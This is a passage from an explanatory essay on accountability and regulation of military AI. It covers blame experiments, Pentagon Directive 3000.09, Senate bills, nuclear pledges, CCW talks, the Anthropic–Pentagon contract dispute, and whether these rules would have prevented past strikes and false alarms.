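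Devitt uses the term "cooked apples", as opposed to bad apples, for good soldiers whose organisation has made it very hard for them to act well, for example by pressing them to comply with an algorithm's assessment. Devitt expects society to punish these soldiers after an incident, while those who built and deployed the system face little accountability. Experiments on blame give some support to this prediction, but they also show that people are surprisingly willing to blame the machine.

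### Whom do people actually blame?

Danaher argues that when something causes harm, people want to find and punish a culprit. If nobody deserves punishment, this desire has no proper target, a mismatch Danaher calls a "retribution gap". This gap could lead people to punish a scapegoat or lose trust in the law. Companies and armies could also encourage the public to blame the robot, a risk that resembles Khlaaf's worry about laundering accountability.

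Kneer and Christen tested these ideas with a version of Sparrow's story in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (2024). They recruited 398 people online in the United States, Japan and Germany, and kept the 307 who passed checks on their attention, reading time and native language. In the story, a general sends an aircraft to attack a factory, and its pilot bombs surrendering soldiers instead. The pilot was an experienced human in half the versions and an AI "fully capable of taking its own decisions" in the others. Participants rated how morally responsible the pilot and the general were, from 1 to 7.

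The differences in the table are measured in standard deviations, which show how much individual answers vary. By convention, 0.5 is a medium difference and 0.8 is a large one.

| | US | Japan | Germany |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Participants | 103 | 87 | 117 |
| Extra responsibility for a human pilot, compared with an AI pilot | 0.62 | 0.80 | 1.22 |
| Extra responsibility for the general when the pilot was an AI | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

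People held the AI less responsible than the human pilot, but they did not find the idea of blaming it absurd, though Sparrow had expected they would. The AI's average rating was above the middle of the scale in the United States and Germany, and close to the middle in Japan. People blamed the general more for sending an AI than for sending a person. The combined blame for the general and the pilot, whether human or AI, was about the same on average.

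Kneer and Christen's results show the opposite of their statement at one point that people partly excuse commanders who work with autonomous systems. The results better support their observation that the general who sent the AI still received less blame than the human pilot did. So when an AI committed the crime, no person took as much blame as the human pilot would have.

The study covered only one invented crime, which the AI committed deliberately. People might respond differently to an accident, or to software that only recommends targets. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* suggests that the details of a case affect blame. In its experiment, participants considered a drone strike on a terrorist that would endanger a child. They blamed a human pilot far more for cancelling the strike than for launching it, but blamed artificial agents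 about equally for either choice.

*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) studied whether people can escape punishment by using a machine, in an experiment with 149 people at a German university. Participants solved logic puzzles and then decided whether another person's pay should depend on their own answers or on those of a substitute. The substitute was another participant for some and an equally accurate algorithm for others. The person affected could then raise or cut the decision-maker's pay by up to €4.

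When the algorithm failed, people who had relied on it ended up with 44 cents more, on average, than people who had failed by themselves. Those who had relied on another person who failed ended up with only 10 cents more. Feier and colleagues conclude that machines may help people avoid punishment, because the first difference was statistically significant and the second was not. This is weak evidence, because the two differences should be tested against each other, and the published figures imply that a gap of that size would arise by chance about one time in five. Participants also did not clearly take advantage of the effect, since 56 per cent delegated to the algorithm and 46 per cent to a person, a difference that could easily be due to chance too.

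In other experiments, reported in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants saw a person as a greater cause than an AI when both intended harm, even if the person was further removed from the result. The paper says this runs counter to the responsibility gap, but that is true only if the gap is a claim about whom people blame. Matthias and Sparrow were asking whom it is fair to blame, and people who always blame a human might be creating moral crumple zones.

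### Would a gap matter by itself?

Sparrow gives two kinds of reason why someone must be able to answer for deaths in war. The first is practical, since armies would behave much worse if nobody could identify those responsible for war crimes. The second is respect, because he says that killing people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them "like vermin", and that their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why.

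A true gap would do little to weaken deterrence. If nobody could have prevented a death by taking reasonable care, the threat of blame would not have made anyone more careful. A false gap is much more dangerous, because officers who could have tested a weapon properly, or kept it out of a city, might persuade others that the machine alone was at fault. Some might prefer a system they didn't understand, because ignorance would give them an excuse. Devitt's account of blame rules out this excuse, since people who keep themselves from being properly informed can still be to blame for what follows.

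Respect is harder to assess. Suppose an army has to destroy several military targets. It expects to kill 20 civilians if it uses soldiers, all through carelessness for which someone could be blamed, and ten if it uses autonomous weapons, with nobody to blame. If having nobody to blame were a grave wrong in itself, the army should perhaps send the soldiers. But civilians who did not know which of them would die would surely choose the autonomous weapons, and it is hard to see how ignoring that choice would show them respect. Having nobody to blame may still matter a little in itself, but not enough to justify ten more deaths.

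Danaher has since argued, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, that a responsibility gap is sometimes welcome. Some decisions have no right answer, and handing them to a machine could spare people the burden of having made them. This might help an officer who must choose which of two towns to defend. But the same burden can make an officer hesitate before an attack, and that hesitation can protect civilians.

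Relatives can get much of what Sparrow thinks they deserve without anyone finding a culprit. Air crash investigators can explain how a machine failed without deciding who was at fault, and a state can pay compensation for a death that was nobody's fault. The families in Minab are still waiting for the Pentagon to explain the strike.

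## Which rules keep people in charge, and would they have worked?

Explanations and compensation come after people have died. Governments have also written rules to keep a person in charge beforehand, but most apply only to autonomous weapons. They barely cover software that recommends targets to people.

As of December 2026, no treaty deals specifically with AI in war. The law of armed conflict covers every attack, whatever the technology. Beyond that, armed forces follow their own governments' policies, and governments have made promises that no court can enforce.

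### The Pentagon's directive

The best-known national policy is Directive 3000.09, an order on autonomous weapons that the Pentagon issued in 2012 and last updated in January 2023. It is the source of the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that a commander can meet this standard by assessing the surroundings and then releasing a weapon that works alone. Breaking Defense (2023) also reported that Michael Horowitz, who led the Pentagon office behind the 2023 update, said the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

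The directive adds procedural requirements. Developers must test weapons in realistic conditions, and senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Supervised weapons that defend a base or ship against incoming fire are exempt from the senior review, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive it in an emergency.

Outsiders can't tell how strict the reviews are. In March 2019, more than six years after the directive first appeared, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had needed a review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). In 2023, officials said that reviews had started, but they would not name the weapons. Congress now requires an annual report on approvals and deployments, and another law covers notifying Congress of waivers, according to AGORA's *National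 Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

The current version of the directive may soon be replaced. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to revise it within 90 days, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026). Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth a week later, concerned that a rushed revision could cut testing short or weaken human judgment. The deadline passed in early September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version.

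The Pentagon approved a revision of its targeting doctrine in April. According to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the revision describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas people initiate them now. The stated reason is that the speed of future wars and adversaries' progress in AI may require completely autonomous systems. Mail.ru's *Bloomberg*, a Russian summary of the same report, adds that the doctrine warns staff against relying too heavily on AI output without human control. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

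Decision-support software falls outside the directive because it is not a weapon. A 2021 Pentagon memo does set out six tenets for "responsible AI" that cover all the department's AI projects. But the official who directed the congressional audit of ten such projects told NPR that the memo is not a department instruction. Four of the ten officials surveyed said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets. The division that teaches staff about the tenets had filled three of its ten approved posts.

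### What Congress might add

In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would turn much of the directive into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) lists the main additions. Operators would need a way to supervise a system and shut it down. The military would have to record the data and logic behind target selection, and keep a register of failures and near misses. The bill would also forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

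The committee that backed the bill also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Republicans accepted the text, which mostly came from two Democrats. The testing office that would check the systems faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds. The House committee's version leaves far more to the Pentagon's discretion. Negotiators were still working on a final text in late November, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*.

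One provision of the Senate bill covers decision support. It would bar the Pentagon from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports, but the bill does not define what that judgment involves.

### Promises between governments

The United States launched a Political Declaration on the military use of AI in 2023. More than 50 governments have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. Unusually, it covers decision-support systems as well as weapons, and it calls for training to reduce automation bias. It is not legally binding. An early version included a commitment to human control over nuclear weapons, but the final version left it out.

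Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made that commitment separately. Jensen and colleagues list the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan, but not Israel or North Korea. The promises differ in form and scope. In a 2022 working paper, the United States, Britain and France promised human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons, and "informing" could cover a warning system. The American and Chinese accounts of the 2024 meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi both recorded a narrower agreement, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

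The American and Chinese statements of autumn 2026 are vaguer. In September the US announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

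So the promise that would matter most for targeting is known only from one official's spoken account. Even if it were written down, it would be unclear what being "involved" requires.

### Two more years of talks in Geneva

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) restricts weapons such as booby traps and blinding lasers. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade, and met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 for a review conference, held every five years. A group of government experts had prepared "elements for an instrument". The group's 2025 working drafts would have prohibited autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully and required human judgment and control over the rest. Human Rights Watch (2026) and two other campaign groups wanted governments to turn the elements into a binding protocol within a year.

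In October, 163 states had backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, and Mother Jones reports that nearly 100 countries pushed to get binding rules quickly. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed starting negotiations, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). But the CCW works by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block a decision. Common Dreams reports that Russia, the United States and Israel opposed binding rules and that Britain declined to back a binding treaty.

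The conference agreed to two more years of talks. The expert group will draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" because governments had never before agreed to write one, but the ICRC called it a missed opportunity.

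The ICRC wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can predict. The treaty would allow other autonomous weapons to attack only military objectives, within limits on area, duration and the presence of civilians. The ban on targeting people makes sense because software has to estimate from proxies whether someone belongs to an armed group.

The opponents have reasons beyond selling weapons. At the previous review conference, in 2021, the United States said that a non-binding text would help clarify what the law already requires and promote responsible behaviour. Russia did not want to commit itself in advance, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*. Consistent with its position, the United States voted for a 2023 UN resolution affirming that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons,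 which Russia opposed. The Pentagon's new doctrine adds a military reason, that an army in which a person must approve each shot might lose to one without that requirement.

Anews' *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (2021) reported that some diplomats also argued a ban would be of little use if the countries making the weapons stayed out. Campaigners point to the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions, which a group of willing states negotiated outside the CCW. Those treaties made the weapons less respectable, but the precedent has weakened. Russia never joined either treaty and has used both weapons in Ukraine. In 2025, Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the landmine treaty because they feared a Russian attack. A ban without Russia would be least reliable in the wars where people most need it, though it might still restrain its members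 and their arms companies.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier can also set limits by contract. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that AI companies accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic was reportedly willing to adapt its usage policies but refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

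Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that autonomous weapons might prove critical for national defence, but said that today's leading models are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. The Pentagon argued that a company should not choose among lawful military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, feared that the armed forces would come to depend on a model and then be unable to use it in an emergency.

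The Pentagon has the better argument about who should make the rules, because voters can remove a government but not a company's management. That argument justifies buying from another company, but it does much less to justify what the government did next. On 27 February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk and stop military contractors from working with it. At the time, the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using any such model in an autonomous weapon.

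Anthropic sued in two courts, with opposite results. In August a federal court in California ruled that one supply chain risk designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026) reports that Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

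Trump's June order applies to more companies than Anthropic. It tells agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026).

Neither of Anthropic's limits covered ranking targets in Maven, which Claude reportedly did. Even if one company refuses such work, it may still go ahead. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) cites a sworn statement by the Pentagon's AI chief that a version of xAI's Grok contributed to Maven workflows during the war with Iran. Those workflows helped direct more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 targets in 96 hours.

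| Rule | Whom it binds | Does it cover decision support? |
|---|---|---|
| Law of armed conflict | Everyone fighting a war | Yes, but only through general duties |
| Directive 3000.09 | The US military, until the Pentagon changes it | No |
| Responsible AI tenets (2021) | Nobody strictly; Pentagon guidance | Yes |
| Political Declaration (2023) | Nobody legally | Yes |
| Nuclear pledges | Nobody legally; seven states have made them | Only for nuclear use, and mostly just the final decision |
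| CCW instrument | Nobody yet | No; the talks concern autonomous weapons |
| Senate defence bill | The US military, if it passes | In part |

### If a person approves a wrong target

The strike on the Minab school would formally have satisfied most of these rules. People approved the target, so neither Directive 3000.09 nor a treaty on autonomous weapons would have applied. The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would not affect Lavender either, because officers approved the strikes.

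Requiring human judgment would not have changed much by itself. In Maven, a person can go from identifying a target to destroying it in four clicks, according to a *New Yorker* report cited by Small Wars Journal (2026). An official could describe each click as human judgment. Just Security examined six Senate bills on military AI and found that nearly all of them rely on human control, but none fully defines it or specifies how much time and information a reviewer needs.

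Some of the more specific proposals would also have missed the error. Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would require AI systems used in applying force to make no more errors than trained operators. Human analysts had overlooked the school for years, so Maven could have met that standard. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would send uncertain or anomalous outputs to a person for further review, but nothing in the database marked the false Minab record as uncertain.

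A 2024 bill by Senator Peter Welch went further than most because it expressly covered decision-support systems that feed into targeting. It would have required the Pentagon to assess these systems' risks every year and whenever an underlying model changed, according to his office's *The Artificial Intelligence Weapons Accountability and Risk Evaluation AWARE Act One Pager* (2024). A good assessment might have discovered that some staff wrongly expected Maven to flag stale intelligence. CSIS proposes treating kill-chain software as a weapon system. That could bring Maven under the directive's testing rules and have a similar effect, though neither measure would have corrected the record itself.

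The law already required attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, and doing so would probably have saved the school. But there was no way to make sure that someone had done it. The Pentagon could make its optional target vetting compulsory for fixed sites, and require a dated check against recent images and public sources before anyone approves a strike. It could also make review by a civilian-harm team compulsory, though that would have been hard to reconcile with Hegseth's cuts to those teams.

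Such a rule need not mention AI, and it would have been the most likely of those considered here to change the outcome. Hegseth has said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". His argument is serious when applied to incoming missiles but weak when applied to a building that had been on file for years.

### If a weapon picks its own target

Existing and proposed rules fit the Patriot shootings of 2003 much better, although the shootings happened before Directive 3000.09 existed. The directive would probably have exempted the Patriot from senior review, as a supervised defensive weapon, but still required testing, training and clear controls. Controls that made it obvious when a launcher would fire by itself could have prevented the destruction of the American F/A-18. The Tornado is a harder case. Testers already knew that the software confused targets,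 and the Army did not tell its Patriot crews, so the directive would have helped only if someone had enforced it.

The ICRC's limits might have helped more. If commanders had allowed automatic fire only during a missile attack, and only in areas closed to friendly aircraft, fewer planes would have been at risk. These limits would have somewhat delayed the response to a surprise attack.

Whether a new treaty would have made a difference at the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia depends on what the drone's operators knew. If they deliberately sent the drone to a civilian station, they broke a rule that already binds Russia, and another treaty would have added little. If they released it to search for fuel tanks by itself, a rule confining autonomous weapons to military objectives would have required them to exclude ordinary petrol stations in advance. But that rule would have bound Russia only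 if Russia had accepted it, and Russia can block any agreement in the CCW.

Inspectors would struggle to enforce a treaty, because a drone such as Anduril's Altius looks the same whether or not it waits for an operator's approval. A treaty would have to require armies to record which mode they used and show those records to someone outside. The Senate bill's records of target selection would be a start, but only inside the American government.

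### If a false warning arrives in a crisis

The nuclear pledges would not have changed the false alarms of 1980 or 1983, because people were in control throughout. The pledges are still worth having because they would rule out a fully automatic version of the Soviet Perimeter system. But they don't cover a leader who personally orders a launch in response to a machine's false alarm.

The Senate bill has the same limit, since it concerns only the decision to launch or detonate. So does Slotkin's, which would prohibit using AI to launch or detonate nuclear weapons, according to her office's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026). Gillibrand's separate bill would go further and ban AI from nuclear targeting, but that ban wouldn't address whether the warning is true.

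Officers caught the American false alarms by checking sensors that did not depend on the faulty part. The most useful rule would therefore require that officers see readings from at least two kinds of sensor, displayed separately from any AI estimate. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans in control of "informing" a nuclear decision. That promise could support such a rule, but it does not specify one.

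The rules cover a conventional crisis less well. If an American drone strayed into Chinese airspace because of a navigation fault, the nuclear pledges would not apply, but the incident channel announced in September could let Washington explain before Beijing responded. China might not believe the explanation, and the channel would be too slow to stop two defence systems from exchanging fire within seconds. Only limits that each side had already built into its own weapons could prevent that.
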